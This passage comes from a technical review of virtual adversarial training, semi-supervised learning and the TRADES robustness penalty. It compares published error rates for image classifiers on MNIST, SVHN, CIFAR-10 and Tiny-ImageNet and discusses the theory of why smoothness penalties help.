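Adversarial training also lowered test error on MNIST. The ℓ2 version achieved 85% of VAT's improvement, and random perturbations achieved more than half. VAT misclassified seven fewer of the 10,000 test images than ℓ2 adversarial training did. With ten runs, that difference is probably not just due to the random starts. But every run used the same test images, and a count of about 70 errors could easily change by eight or so on a new test set. The MNIST figures match those in the 2015 paper to rounding, so both papers probably report the same experiment.

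Early results with very little data are consistent with this. In 2015 Miyato and colleagues built two artificial problems, each with 16 training points in 100 dimensions, and repeated each 50 times with new samples. Adversarial training and VAT both had much lower test error than weight decay, dropout or random perturbations. VAT and standard training both ended with no training errors, so VAT's advantage was entirely in classifying new points. Adversarial training's penalty uses labels and VAT's does not, but both help when overfitting is the main problem.

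The missing CIFAR-10 rows matter more for the contrast between the two methods. Without them, the familiar claim that VAT raises accuracy on photographs while adversarial training lowers it relies on comparing results from papers that used different networks, attacks and budgets. Label-based adversarial training does not always lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), clean accuracy rose from 94.63% to 97.07% with a radius of 2/255, though in a network with a separate mode for clean images.

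VAT's gain on CIFAR-10 is 86 images out of 10,000, or 13% of the errors, which is many times the spread between runs. But Miyato and colleagues deliberately chose a weak baseline. They wanted a "mediocre enough" network so that they could credit any improvement to the penalty and not to the architecture. Other architectures of the time lowered the error by more than VAT did. A residual network with 1,001 layers had an error of 4.62%, and a DenseNet, whose layers each receive the outputs of earlier ones, had 3.46%.

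### Choosing ε by validation accuracy

On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues started their search for VAT's ε at 0.05, and 2.0 gave the best accuracy on the held-out images. In the quadratic formula, the penalty is proportional to ε², so the penalty at 0.05 is 1/1,600 of the penalty at 2.0, which is practically standard training. A search that includes such a setting will rarely end with a network worse than the baseline. In their experiments with few labels, however, accuracy fell once ε passed its best value, which they attributed to the network smoothing its predictions over images that no longer looked natural.

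VAT avoids the loss of accuracy even though its perturbations can be large. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with few labels, the perturbed images at the best ε were close to unrecognisable. On MNIST, the best ε was 2.0, and Tsipras and colleagues found that PGD training lowered clean accuracy at ℓ2 budgets of both 1.5 and 2.5. If both groups scaled pixels from 0 to 1, VAT lowered test error at a perturbation length where training against a strong attack with labels would probably have raised it. The networks were different, so the comparison only suggests that the strength of the search matters as well as the budget. At such lengths, VAT's single step may find a perturbation much weaker than the worst one available, because it relies on a formula for small perturbations.

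The values of ε for CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret because Miyato and colleagues whitened the images before training, using a linear transformation that removes the correlations between pixel values. An ε of 8 on whitened images does not correspond to any fixed budget in brightness steps, so comparing it with the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would be misleading.

They also tested whether VAT made the CIFAR-10 network more robust. On perturbed images that people could still barely recognise, the network trained with VAT made far fewer errors than the same network trained without it. But they generated those perturbations with VAT's own search, which is a much weaker attack than PGD or AutoAttack.

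### Is the advantage over random directions only less noise?

VAT beat random perturbations on both data sets, and one possible reason is that the gradient of its penalty is less noisy. Random directions change at every step, which makes the gradient vary a lot between updates. Power iteration makes the direction more predictable. On MNIST, the standard deviation of the penalty's gradient, relative to its average size, was up to three times as large with random perturbations as with VAT.

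Miyato and colleagues tested this explanation by averaging the gradients from nine random perturbations at each update, which should cut the noise from the random directions to about a third. They set ε to 2.0 for both methods and used α = 7, the best value, for random perturbation training. At the start of training, the averaged gradients were no noisier than VAT's. Random perturbation training still had a higher error than VAT with α = 1, so lower variance alone does not explain VAT's lead. Miyato and colleagues attributed the rest of the lead to taking the maximum, because a network that is too sensitive in one direction needs smoothing in that direction.

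The random penalty worked best at α = 7, where the quadratic formula makes it at most about 8% as strong as VAT's on an MNIST image. A stronger random penalty apparently did not help, which favours the paper's explanation over the possibility that VAT won simply by smoothing harder. The result also suggests that the quadratic formula is a poor guide at ε = 2.0.

### Later experiments with all labels

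VAT improved accuracy only slightly on MNIST when the baseline was stronger. In *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning*, Park, Park and colleagues (2017) used a convolutional network and ran each method eight times. Test error was 0.53% with dropout alone, 0.51% with adversarial training and 0.50% with VAT. VAT reduced errors by three images out of 10,000, compared with 47 in the fully connected network. The reduction was no larger than the standard deviation between the baseline runs.

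The evidence for the gain is stronger on CIFAR-10. Park and colleagues reached an error of 5.65% with their own version of VAT, close to the original 5.81%, though they gave no result for the same network without any such penalty. They did report results with and without VAT for their own method, adversarial dropout, which switches off the hidden units whose absence changes the prediction most. Adding VAT lowered the error from 5.27% to 4.40% for one version of adversarial dropout and from 5.24% to 4.73% for another. The standard deviations over five runs were at most 0.12 points. This is good evidence that VAT can further improve a network that a different kind of penalty has already improved.

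Osada, Ahsan and colleagues reran the original VAT code with all labels in *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training* (2020). The error on SVHN's house numbers was 2.34%, or 2.22% when they also shifted the images at random. The error on CIFAR-10 was 8.175%, without whitening or altered copies of the images. They did not train the same network without VAT, so the size of the gain is unknown.

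In their main experiment, they searched for perturbations in the code of a generative model called Glow instead of in the pixels. Glow converts an image into a code and back without loss. The resulting images looked realistic, whereas VAT's had visible artefacts. With the same classifier, CIFAR-10 error fell from 8.175% with ordinary VAT to 5.24%. A different generative model, which blurred the images, gave an error of 8.05%, hardly better than ordinary VAT. A smoothness penalty seems to help most when the perturbed images still resemble images the classifier might receive.

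All of these experiments used fairly small convolutional networks. They do not show how much VAT with all labels would improve the accuracy of a WideResNet or a vision transformer, which already makes far fewer errors after standard training.

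## Virtual adversarial training with few labels: what unlabelled images add

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled images and many more unlabelled ones. Researchers usually simulate this by removing most of the labels from a standard data set. VAT's smoothness penalty needs no labels, so it can apply to both the labelled and unlabelled images. VAT's largest gains in accuracy came from semi-supervised experiments.

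Unlabelled images can help only if the way images are distributed is related to their classes. The usual premise is the cluster assumption, which is that images of the same class lie together in dense regions, with sparse regions between classes. If this assumption holds, the best decision boundary runs through the sparse regions, and unlabelled images help to locate them.

### Eight labelled points and a thousand unlabelled ones

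Miyato and colleagues demonstrated the idea on points in a plane. They generated 8 labelled points from two classes and 1,000 unlabelled points, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. After ten updates the network's decision boundary still ran through clusters, so points in the same cluster got different labels. By the end of training the boundary had moved out of the clusters, and points in the same cluster got the same label.

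The penalty comes mostly from points near the boundary, so it is large when the boundary cuts through a cluster. Moving the boundary into a gap between clusters removes most of the penalty.

The ordinary loss on the eight labelled points determines which label each cluster gets, and the label then spreads to neighbouring points. Miyato and colleagues compared this to label propagation, an older technique that passes labels from each point to those nearby.

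### Results on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10

On real images, Miyato and colleagues compared VAT with random perturbation training, which applies the same penalty in a random direction. Both methods used the same network and the same labelled and unlabelled images. The table gives test error in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Data set and number of labels | Random perturbations | VAT |
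|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 6.81 ± 1.30 | 1.36 ± 0.03 |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 1.58 ± 0.54 | 1.27 ± 0.11 |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 8.41 ± 0.24 | 6.83 ± 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 18.56 ± 0.29 | 14.87 ± 0.13 |

On MNIST, VAT with 100 labels made only about 25 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images than standard training with all 60,000 labels, which had an error of 1.11% on a nearly identical network. On CIFAR-10, VAT with few labels was much less accurate than training with all the labels. Handwritten digits probably fit the cluster assumption better than photographs do, since two photographs of dogs can differ in almost every pixel.

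The choice of perturbation direction also mattered more with few labels than with full labels. On CIFAR-10, VAT beat random perturbations by 3.7 points with few labels and by 0.5 points when every image had a label, though the two comparisons used different networks.

Shinoda, Worrall and Brostow (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Ladder Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, got a weaker result for VAT on MNIST, with an error of 2.14% for 100 labels and 5.38% for 50. They used a different network, limited the perturbation by its ℓ∞ norm and tuned the settings only roughly. With 1,000 labels their error was 1.11%, slightly lower than the original result. When labels are very scarce, VAT seems to depend more on its settings and on which images have labels.

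### Adding entropy minimisation

For SVHN and CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues also tried a second penalty, on the entropy of each prediction:

entropy = −(the sum over classes k of pₖ log pₖ)

Entropy is zero when the network is certain and largest when it gives every class the same probability. With two classes it is 0.325 for (0.9, 0.1) and 0.693 for (0.5, 0.5). The entropy penalty discourages the network from being equally undecided on every input, which the smoothness penalty alone allows.

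On a larger network, adding entropy minimisation to VAT cut its error from 5.77% to 4.28% on SVHN and from 14.18% to 13.15% on CIFAR-10. Miyato and colleagues repeated the comparison with small random shifts applied to the training images, plus flips for CIFAR-10. With these changes, entropy minimisation cut the error from 5.42% to 3.86% on SVHN and from 11.36% to 10.55% on CIFAR-10.

Entropy minimisation depends on VAT's smoothness penalty more than that penalty depends on entropy minimisation. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, tried each penalty on two interlocking crescents of points. VAT placed the boundary in the gap between the crescents. Entropy minimisation alone produced a very confident network whose boundary cut through both crescents and bent around individual points. A network can make its predictions more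 confident by scaling up its scores, wherever the boundary lies. VAT's penalty is large when the boundary cuts through a crescent, because points close together on either side of it get different predictions.

### Tuned baselines and unsuitable unlabelled images

Miyato and colleagues did not report what their networks would have achieved with the few labels alone. Their results therefore show how much VAT gained over random perturbations but not how much the unlabelled images contributed. Oliver and colleagues measured that contribution using the same network for every method, a WideResNet 28 layers deep and twice the usual width. They gave each method, and the baseline without unlabelled images, 1,000 trials to find good settings.

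They compared VAT with three other ways of using unlabelled images. The Π-Model penalises differences between predictions for the same image under different random noise. Mean Teacher compares the network's predictions with those of a second network, whose parameters are a running average of the first network's. Pseudo-labelling treats the network's confident predictions as true labels. The table gives test error in per cent.

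| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26 | 12.83 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 17.78 | 7.62 |
| Π-Model | 16.37 | 7.19 |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87 | 5.65 |
| VAT | 13.86 | 5.63 |
| VAT with entropy minimisation | 13.13 | 5.35 |

Against the stronger, carefully tuned baseline, VAT still removed about a third of the errors on CIFAR-10 and more than half on SVHN, whereas with full labels it had removed 13% on CIFAR-10. Other published gains shrank against this baseline. An earlier paper had reported that the Π-Model cut CIFAR-10 error from 34.85% to 12.36%, a gain of more than 22 points. Oliver and colleagues found a gain of less than four points, mostly because their baseline was so much better.

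They also found two ways to match VAT on CIFAR-10 without unlabelled images. The first was to train a much larger network, with strong regularisation, on only the 4,000 labelled images, which gave an error of 13.4%. They acknowledged that this comparison is unfair to VAT, which might have improved the larger network too. The second was to train the original network on labelled ImageNet photographs, shrunk to CIFAR-10's size, and then on the 4,000 images. This gave an error of 12.09%, or 12.91% without the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10's. The same approach did not work well for house numbers, which look little like anything in ImageNet.

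Unlabelled images can also do harm. In another experiment, Oliver and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart CIFAR-10's six kinds of animal, using 400 labelled images of each. The unlabelled images came from four classes, and the researchers varied how many of those were among the six animals. All the methods did worse when the classes did not match, and adding mismatched images could give a higher error than using no unlabelled images. The researchers did not retune the settings for this experiment, so some of the harm may have been avoidable.

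The cluster assumption suggests why mismatched images are a problem. Photographs of trucks may form their own cluster, but none of the six animal labels fits it. The penalty still tends to move the decision boundary out of this cluster, and the boundary's new position may separate cats from dogs less well.

Having few labels also makes it harder to choose ε by measuring accuracy on held-out images, because those images need labels too. On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues trained with 100 labels but used another 1,000 to choose their settings. Oliver and colleagues calculated that measuring an error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, could take nearly 20,000 labelled images. That is a worst-case figure, but in their experiments, a held-out set a tenth the size of the labelled training set was also too small to tell apart the methods they compared.

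### Why smoothing can correct wrong virtual labels

Early in training with few labels, many of the network's predictions on unlabelled images are wrong. VAT uses these predictions as virtual labels, so it could reinforce the mistakes. Two theoretical papers give conditions under which smoothing leads to the right answers.

In *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2019) studied classifiers whose answer never changes within a distance ε of any image in a clear region, meaning a region where one class is clearly more probable than any other. From these classifiers, they chose the one with the fewest errors on n labelled images. They proved that if ε and the share δ of images outside the clear regions are both small enough, this classifier agrees with the best possible one on at least a share 1 − δ of all images. The probability that this fails shrinks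 exponentially as n grows.

The proof works because the boundary cannot enter a clear region. The classifier must give one answer throughout each connected region, and the labelled images only have to decide which answer, by majority. (The paper's formula counts an image as unstable only if every perturbation changes the answer. No classifier could ever fail that test, since a perturbation of zero changes nothing. The proof needs "some perturbation" in place of "every".)

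Their own experiment shows how far actual training can fall short of this ideal. With 20 labels on MNIST, VAT reached an accuracy of only 67.04%. A modified version reached 96.32%, so 20 labels were enough to identify the digits. The modified version adds artificial points near the current boundary and trains the network to treat them as belonging to no class, which moves the boundary towards regions with little data. Its accuracy also fluctuated much less than VAT's from one pass through the data to the next.

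Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, dealt with wrong labels more directly. They assumed that an initial classifier has labelled every image, with some mistakes, and that a new classifier learns from these labels while a penalty discourages it from changing its answer near any image. Two images count as neighbours if some point is within the allowed perturbation of both. The theory then needs two conditions:

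- Expansion: take any set of images that makes up a small enough share of its class. The set together with its neighbours must make up at least c times that share, or the whole class.
- Separation: only a small share μ of images may lie so close to another class that an allowed perturbation changes their true label.

Suppose the initial classifier is wrong on less than a third of every class, and expansion holds with c above 3 for sets as large as its mistakes. (If the largest share of mistakes in any class is a, the value of c in the formula can be at most 1/a.) Wei and colleagues proved that the best new classifier then satisfies

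new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × initial error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

With an initial error of 15% in every class, c = 6 and μ = 0.1%, the new error is at most 6% + 0.24% = 6.24%. At c = 3, the first term equals the initial error, so the bound no longer guarantees an improvement.

By expansion, a patch of wrongly labelled images has more correctly labelled neighbours in the same class than it has images. The penalty pushes the patch and its neighbours towards a common answer. Correcting the patch changes fewer labels than spreading its wrong answer to all those neighbours, so the penalty favours the correction.

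Expansion can hold for a class of images even though two photographs of the same class are usually far apart, because it is a condition on all the images that could occur. Wei and colleagues do not expect it to hold within a training set. In their example, the images of a class follow a bell curve in every direction, and two images are neighbours if the distance between them is no more than the standard deviation along a single direction. If a flat boundary cuts the class in half, adding the neighbours of one half moves the boundary by one standard deviation and raises that half's share from 50% to 84%. Any other half of the class would grow by at least as much. Yet in thousands of dimensions, one standard deviation is a tiny fraction of the distance between two typical images.

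A more realistic test used an image generator. It started with generated images that a classifier got wrong and searched the generator's possible outputs for similar images that the classifier got right. The images it found were much closer to the misclassified ones than the nearest of 100,000 generated training images. This supports expansion for generated images, though real photographs may be less well connected.

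Both theorems assume a classifier that minimises its objective perfectly and a penalty that covers every allowed perturbation, so neither describes VAT exactly. VAT checks one perturbation per image, and its virtual labels change throughout training. The theorems are still relevant to why adversarial training loses accuracy. If the classes are well separated, even an exact search for the worst perturbation need not lower accuracy, because the true labels hardly change within the budget. On this account, a strong search lowers accuracy only when there is another problem, such as a budget large enough to move images into other classes or a network that cannot fit the smooth solution.

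A larger ε also makes one condition easier to meet and the other harder. It gives each image more neighbours, which increases c, but it brings more images within reach of another class, which increases μ. The best ε should therefore be an intermediate value.

### VAT's perturbations are not always tiny

VAT does not have to use smaller perturbations than adversarial training does, so perturbation size may not explain its good clean accuracy. Oliver and colleagues describe the perturbation as "tiny", and Osada and colleagues argue that VAT can work only very close to each image because its search relies on a formula for small changes. But that formula determines only the perturbation's direction, and its length is ε, however large ε may be.

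On CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues got the best accuracy with an ε large enough to make images almost unrecognisable, and larger values lowered accuracy. At the smallest values they tried, which were much lower, people could hardly tell the perturbed images from the originals.

Whitening the CIFAR-10 images also affects which changes a given ε allows. Photographs vary a lot in their broad areas of light and dark and much less in fine detail. Whitening rescales these patterns so that they all vary equally. Because ε limits the length of a step in the whitened data, VAT can change pixel values much more along broad patterns, where photographs differ most, than in fine detail.

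Whitening the images may have helped VAT. When Osada and colleagues ran the original code without whitening, VAT's error with 4,000 labels was 16.92%, compared with 14.18% in the original experiment with the same network design. The difference doesn't isolate whitening's effect on the penalty, because whitening could have helped the network in other ways, and Osada and colleagues kept the original code's ε of 10, which Miyato and colleagues had chosen for whitened images.

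SVHN gives a clearer comparison, because Oliver and colleagues did not whiten those images. They scaled the pixel values to between −1 and 1 and used an ε of 1, which is an ℓ2 length of 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The standard CIFAR-10 comparisons use the same perturbation size, and adversarially trained networks lose about four points of clean accuracy there. VAT's perturbations on SVHN were therefore no smaller, although house numbers may tolerate larger changes than photographs of animals do.

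In *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Suzuki and Sato (2020) kept the same pixel scale but increased ε gradually during training, up to 5. VAT's error on SVHN was 5.17% with this schedule, compared with 5.32% at a constant ε of 1. An ε of 5 is a length of 2.5 on the usual scale, longer than any perturbation inside the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. However, they reported results for the network with the best accuracy on held-out images, which may have come from before ε reached its maximum.

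On CIFAR-10, also with entropy minimisation, they found that both the final value of ε and the way it grows matter. Raising a constant ε from 6 to 10 increased the error from 13.68% to 14.31%, while increasing ε gradually to 10 lowered it to 13.26%. Their explanation is that VAT always perturbs an image by the full length ε, so training with a large constant ε never checks the predictions at shorter distances. A gradual increase smooths the predictions near each image first. The differences are only about twice the standard deviation between runs, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

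VAT's weak search at large ε is a better candidate for part of the explanation. One weakness is that the sign of the perturbation depends on the random start. Kim and colleagues showed that in a two-class linear classifier the worse of the two signs always points towards the boundary, at least for small ε. The difference in divergence between the two is approximately

⅓ × p(1 − p)(2p − 1) × ε³‖w‖³

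where p is the probability of the more likely class. For the classifier with two inputs in the worked example above, this gives 0.037, which is also the difference between the exact values of 0.086 and 0.050. The difference grows with the cube of ε, while the penalty itself grows with the square, so choosing the wrong sign costs VAT more of its strength at large ε. Kim and colleagues try both signs and keep the worse one, but they combined this with their other changes and did not report its separate effect on accuracy.

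### Methods that overtook VAT

By 2020 several methods had lower error than VAT with the same number of labels. Some still searched for the worst-case change to an image, but considered different kinds of change. Suzuki and Sato's search included rotating, stretching and shearing the image as well as adding noise. Their error was 11.26% with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and 2.86% with 1,000 labels on SVHN, compared with 13.26% and 5.17% for the best VAT results in the same experiments.

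Their results also show that a worst-case search can improve accuracy. Without the gradual increase in ε, their method had an error of 11.70% on CIFAR-10 and 3.10% on SVHN. When they chose the transformations and noise at random instead, the error rose to 12.71% and 6.06%. The search probably helped because a slightly rotated image of a cat still shows a cat. In the terms of Wei and colleagues, such transformations give each image more neighbours of its own class without bringing it closer to images of other classes.

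Osada and colleagues obtained an even larger improvement on CIFAR-10 by searching for perturbations in the latent code of the generative model Glow, as they had done with full labels. With 4,000 labels, the error fell from 16.92% to 9.94%, and from 11.36% to 7.34% when the training images were shifted and flipped. The generative model must be trained first.

MixMatch, a 2019 method, uses no adversarial search. It trains the network to predict consistently when images are randomly changed, and it also uses pseudo-labels and blends of pairs of images. Suzuki and Sato found that MixMatch had a lower error than their own method on CIFAR-10 and about the same error on SVHN, although MixMatch's inventors had averaged the network's parameters over training and measured the error differently.

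## TRADES: a similar smoothness penalty with a strong attack

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) introduced TRADES, a defence that adds a smoothness penalty to the ordinary loss. As in VAT, the penalty grows with the change in the network's own prediction near each image and does not use the label. On CIFAR-10, TRADES still lowers clean accuracy about as much as adversarial training does, which suggests that leaving out the label is not why VAT keeps its clean accuracy.

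### How the two losses differ

In the notation used for VAT, the TRADES objective is:

minimise over θ: the average of loss(x, y) + (1/λ) × the average of max‖r‖∞≤ε KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r))

Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ, so a small λ means a strong penalty. Their paper allows other measures of the difference between the two predictions, but their code uses the KL divergence. Apart from the norm, the formula is the same as VAT's, with 1/λ in place of α. The two methods differ more in how they implement the formula.

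| | VAT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Search | one power iteration from a random direction | ten gradient steps from a slightly noisy copy |
| Size of perturbation | ℓ2 length of exactly ε | ℓ∞ size of at most ε |
| Choice of ε | best clean accuracy on held-out images | 0.031 on CIFAR-10, about 8/255 |
| Weight of the penalty | 1 | 1 or 6 in the main experiments |
| Clean prediction p(x) during the update | fixed | free to change |

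TRADES starts its search by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the clean image, because the gradient of the divergence is zero there. VAT starts from a random direction for the same reason. TRADES then runs PGD on the divergence in steps of 0.007 per pixel value. Taking several steps lets it follow curvature in the divergence that VAT's single step misses.

For very small perturbations, the TRADES and VAT penalties measure the same thing. Helland and VanHoudnos expanded the TRADES penalty in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* and got ½rᵀHr, the quadratic formula behind VAT.

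The TRADES budget is not unusually large either. Its ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 is about as severe as an ℓ2 budget of 1.2, using the conversion factor of a little under 40 estimated above for CIFAR-10 networks. VAT used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on SVHN, and later experiments raised it to 2.5.

### Clean error and boundary error

The TRADES penalty comes from a way of splitting robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy. An image counts towards robust error if the network misclassifies it after some allowed perturbation, including no perturbation at all. This can happen because the network already gets the clean image wrong, or because it gets the clean image right and a perturbation changes the answer. No image fits both descriptions, so

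robust error = clean error + boundary error

where boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained a WideResNet with 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy. Its clean error is 15.08%, its boundary error is 28.31%, and the two add up to a robust error of 43.39%.

Training cannot minimise these errors directly, because a count of mistakes gives no useful gradient. The ordinary loss stands in for clean error. To find a stand-in for boundary error, Zhang and colleagues first drop the condition that the network must be right about the clean image:

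boundary error ≤ the share of all images within ε of the decision boundary

An image lies within ε of the boundary when some allowed perturbation changes the network's answer, and checking this requires no label. TRADES then replaces the count with a smooth measure of how much the prediction can change. This removes the label from the penalty and extends the penalty to misclassified images near the boundary, even though in a two-class problem changing the answer on such an image would make it correct.

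Zhang and colleagues proved that no tighter upper bound on robust error holds for every data distribution. They also tested their bound on a network that distinguishes ones from threes in MNIST. It exceeded the measured robust error by less than 0.007, but that error was only about 0.006, so the bound was about twice the true value even on this very easy task.

### What happens as the penalty gets stronger

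Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of 1/λ and tested each network with 20-step PGD. The table gives each network's accuracy on ordinary inputs and under attack, in per cent, and the boundary error, which is the difference between them.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 51.85 |
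| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 34.15 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 32.65 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

Each increase in the weight lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, but the robust gain per point of clean accuracy lost shrank as the weight grew. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered clean accuracy by 1.75 points and raised robust accuracy by 11.18. Going from 4 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.18 points and raised robust accuracy by only 0.39. In that last step, boundary error (correct answers that an attack could change) fell by 1.57 points, but a rise in clean error (answers that were wrong without any attack) offset three-quarters of the fall.

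Even at the smallest weight, 0.1, which is a tenth of VAT's usual weight, TRADES had a clean accuracy about 1.7 points below Bunzel's ResNet-18 baseline of 93.02%, though the training recipes differ. In the quadratic formula, the weight times ε² sets the penalty's strength. Using the ℓ2 equivalent of 1.2 for TRADES's ε, this product is 0.14 for TRADES at a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.25 for VAT on SVHN. The data sets differ and the formula is rough at this size, but a heavier weight does not look like the whole reason TRADES loses accuracy.

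On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the same method had little effect on clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 99.41% to 99.16% and raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%.

A large enough weight makes the penalty dominate the ordinary loss. When Helland and VanHoudnos trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a weight of 10,000, it classified every image as a ship, so no perturbation could change its prediction.

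### One logistic unit with and without the label

A single logistic unit shows how the label changes what the penalty measures. The unit computes a score and turns it into probabilities for two classes. Suppose an attack can move the score by 1 in either direction. If the unit gives the true class a probability p, the attack can raise the cross-entropy loss by

log(p + (1 − p) × e)

This is log(0.9 + 0.272) = 0.159 at p = 0.9 and log(0.1 + 2.446) = 0.935 at p = 0.1. The largest KL divergence the attack can cause is 0.059 in both cases.

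| Probability of the true class | Rise in label loss | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.159 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.620 | 0.120 |
| 0.1 | 0.935 | 0.059 |
| 0.01 | 0.994 | 0.007 |

Adversarial training therefore acts mostly on inputs that the unit gets wrong, while the KL penalty acts mostly on inputs near the decision boundary and is almost zero for confident mistakes.

At p = 0.1, the attack on the label loss lowers the probability of the true class to 0.04, while the attack on the KL divergence raises it to 0.23. The KL penalty discourages that rise, which makes the mistake harder to correct.

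We can calculate the size of this effect by assuming that training can only raise or lower the unit's score by a constant. At p = 0.1, the ordinary loss has a gradient of 0.9 towards the true class. The KL penalty has a gradient in the opposite direction, of 0.042 when both predictions can change, as in TRADES, and 0.132 when the clean prediction stays fixed, as in VAT. The TRADES penalty, with a weight of 6, therefore cancels 0.25 of the 0.9, and the VAT penalty, with a weight of 1, cancels 0.13. Both slow the unit's learning but don't stop it from reaching the right answer. At p = 0.9, the same penalty gradients point towards the true class and make a correct answer more confident.

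Adversarial training and TRADES also treat ambiguous inputs differently. If an image could reasonably belong to either class, the best prediction is close to 0.5, where the label loss rises by five times the KL penalty. Adversarial training strongly pushes the model to confidently predict whichever label the image happens to have. The KL penalty is also near its highest there, but it favours neither class.

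A label-free penalty with the same weight should therefore interfere less with clean accuracy, because it is never larger than the rise in the label loss and is much smaller when the model makes a mistake. Experiments can test how much of the difference between the methods this explains.

### The strength of the search matters more than the label

Zhang and colleagues compared several training methods on CIFAR-10, covering weak and strong searches, with and without labels. They report 95.29% clean accuracy for standard training of their WideResNet. In the table, "label" refers to the part of the loss meant to make the network robust, and robust accuracy is measured against 20-step PGD.

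| Training method | Label | Search | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | yes | none | 95.34% | 0% |
| Stability training | no | random noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | yes | PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | no | ten steps | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | no | ten steps | 84.92% | 56.61% |

The input-gradient penalty discourages the label loss from changing quickly around each image. Stability training penalises differences between predictions for a clean image and a copy with random noise, much like random perturbation training. Only the input-gradient penalty uses the label, but both methods kept nearly all of the clean accuracy and had almost no robustness. The methods with a multi-step search lost 6 to 11 points of clean accuracy, whether or not they used the label.

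This comparison is limited because Zhang and colleagues give only one result for each of the two weak methods, and a penalty with too little weight would also preserve clean accuracy and provide no robustness. The results for the strong searches are more informative because those methods clearly changed the network.

At a weight of 1, TRADES had 1.3 points more clean accuracy than the network from Mądry and colleagues, and slightly more robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also trained their own network by the method of Mądry and colleagues, and its clean accuracy was 85.49%, 3.1 points below TRADES. Both differences are in the direction expected from the logistic example. But adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy by 8.0 points in the first network and 9.8 in the second, so removing the label recovered about a sixth of the loss relative to the first and a third relative to the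 second.

This modest advantage disappears in some experiments. In their 2026 work on Robust Alignment, Wang and colleagues trained networks with PGD and with TRADES and tested them with AutoAttack. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Data set and network | Clean, PGD training | Clean, TRADES | Robust, PGD training | Robust, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% | 79.67% | 46.74% | 47.62% |
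| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% | 85.35% | 50.96% | 51.88% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% | 55.39% | 25.02% | 24.51% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% | 59.51% | 27.27% | 27.71% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% | 46.75% | 17.07% | 16.60% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.79% | 51.14% | 20.00% | 20.02% |

On CIFAR-10, TRADES had two to three points less clean accuracy than PGD training and about one point more robust accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet with the larger network, it had over three points more clean accuracy and the same robust accuracy. A smoothness penalty may have an advantage when a network misclassifies half of the images, since it puts less pressure on the network to correct its mistakes, but one result is weak evidence. In every row, the two methods differed by less than four points in clean accuracy. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both were at least ten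 points below Bunzel's baseline for standard training.

### VAT's penalty in robust training

VAT gained most from unlabelled images, so a similar penalty with a strong attack might gain from them too. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They applied the TRADES penalty, with weight 6 and a ten-step attack at 8/255, to the 50,000 labelled images and 500,000 unlabelled ones from a larger collection. They also added VAT's entropy penalty at several weights. The table gives results for a WideResNet-40-2, a fairly small network, under a PGD attack tuned to be as damaging as possible.

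| Unlabelled images | Weight of entropy penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 81.3% | 52.1% |
| 500,000 | 0 | 81.5% | 53.6% |
| 500,000 | 0.1 | 77.9% | 52.9% |
| 500,000 | 0.6 | 60.0% | 43.4% |
| 500,000 | 3.0 | 19.1% | 15.4% |

Using eleven times as many images raised clean accuracy by only 0.2 points and robust accuracy by 1.5. A larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, reached 83.2% clean accuracy and 56.5% robust accuracy with the unlabelled images and no entropy penalty. The public TRADES network, which used only labelled images, reached 84.9% clean accuracy, and 55.4% robust accuracy under the same attack.

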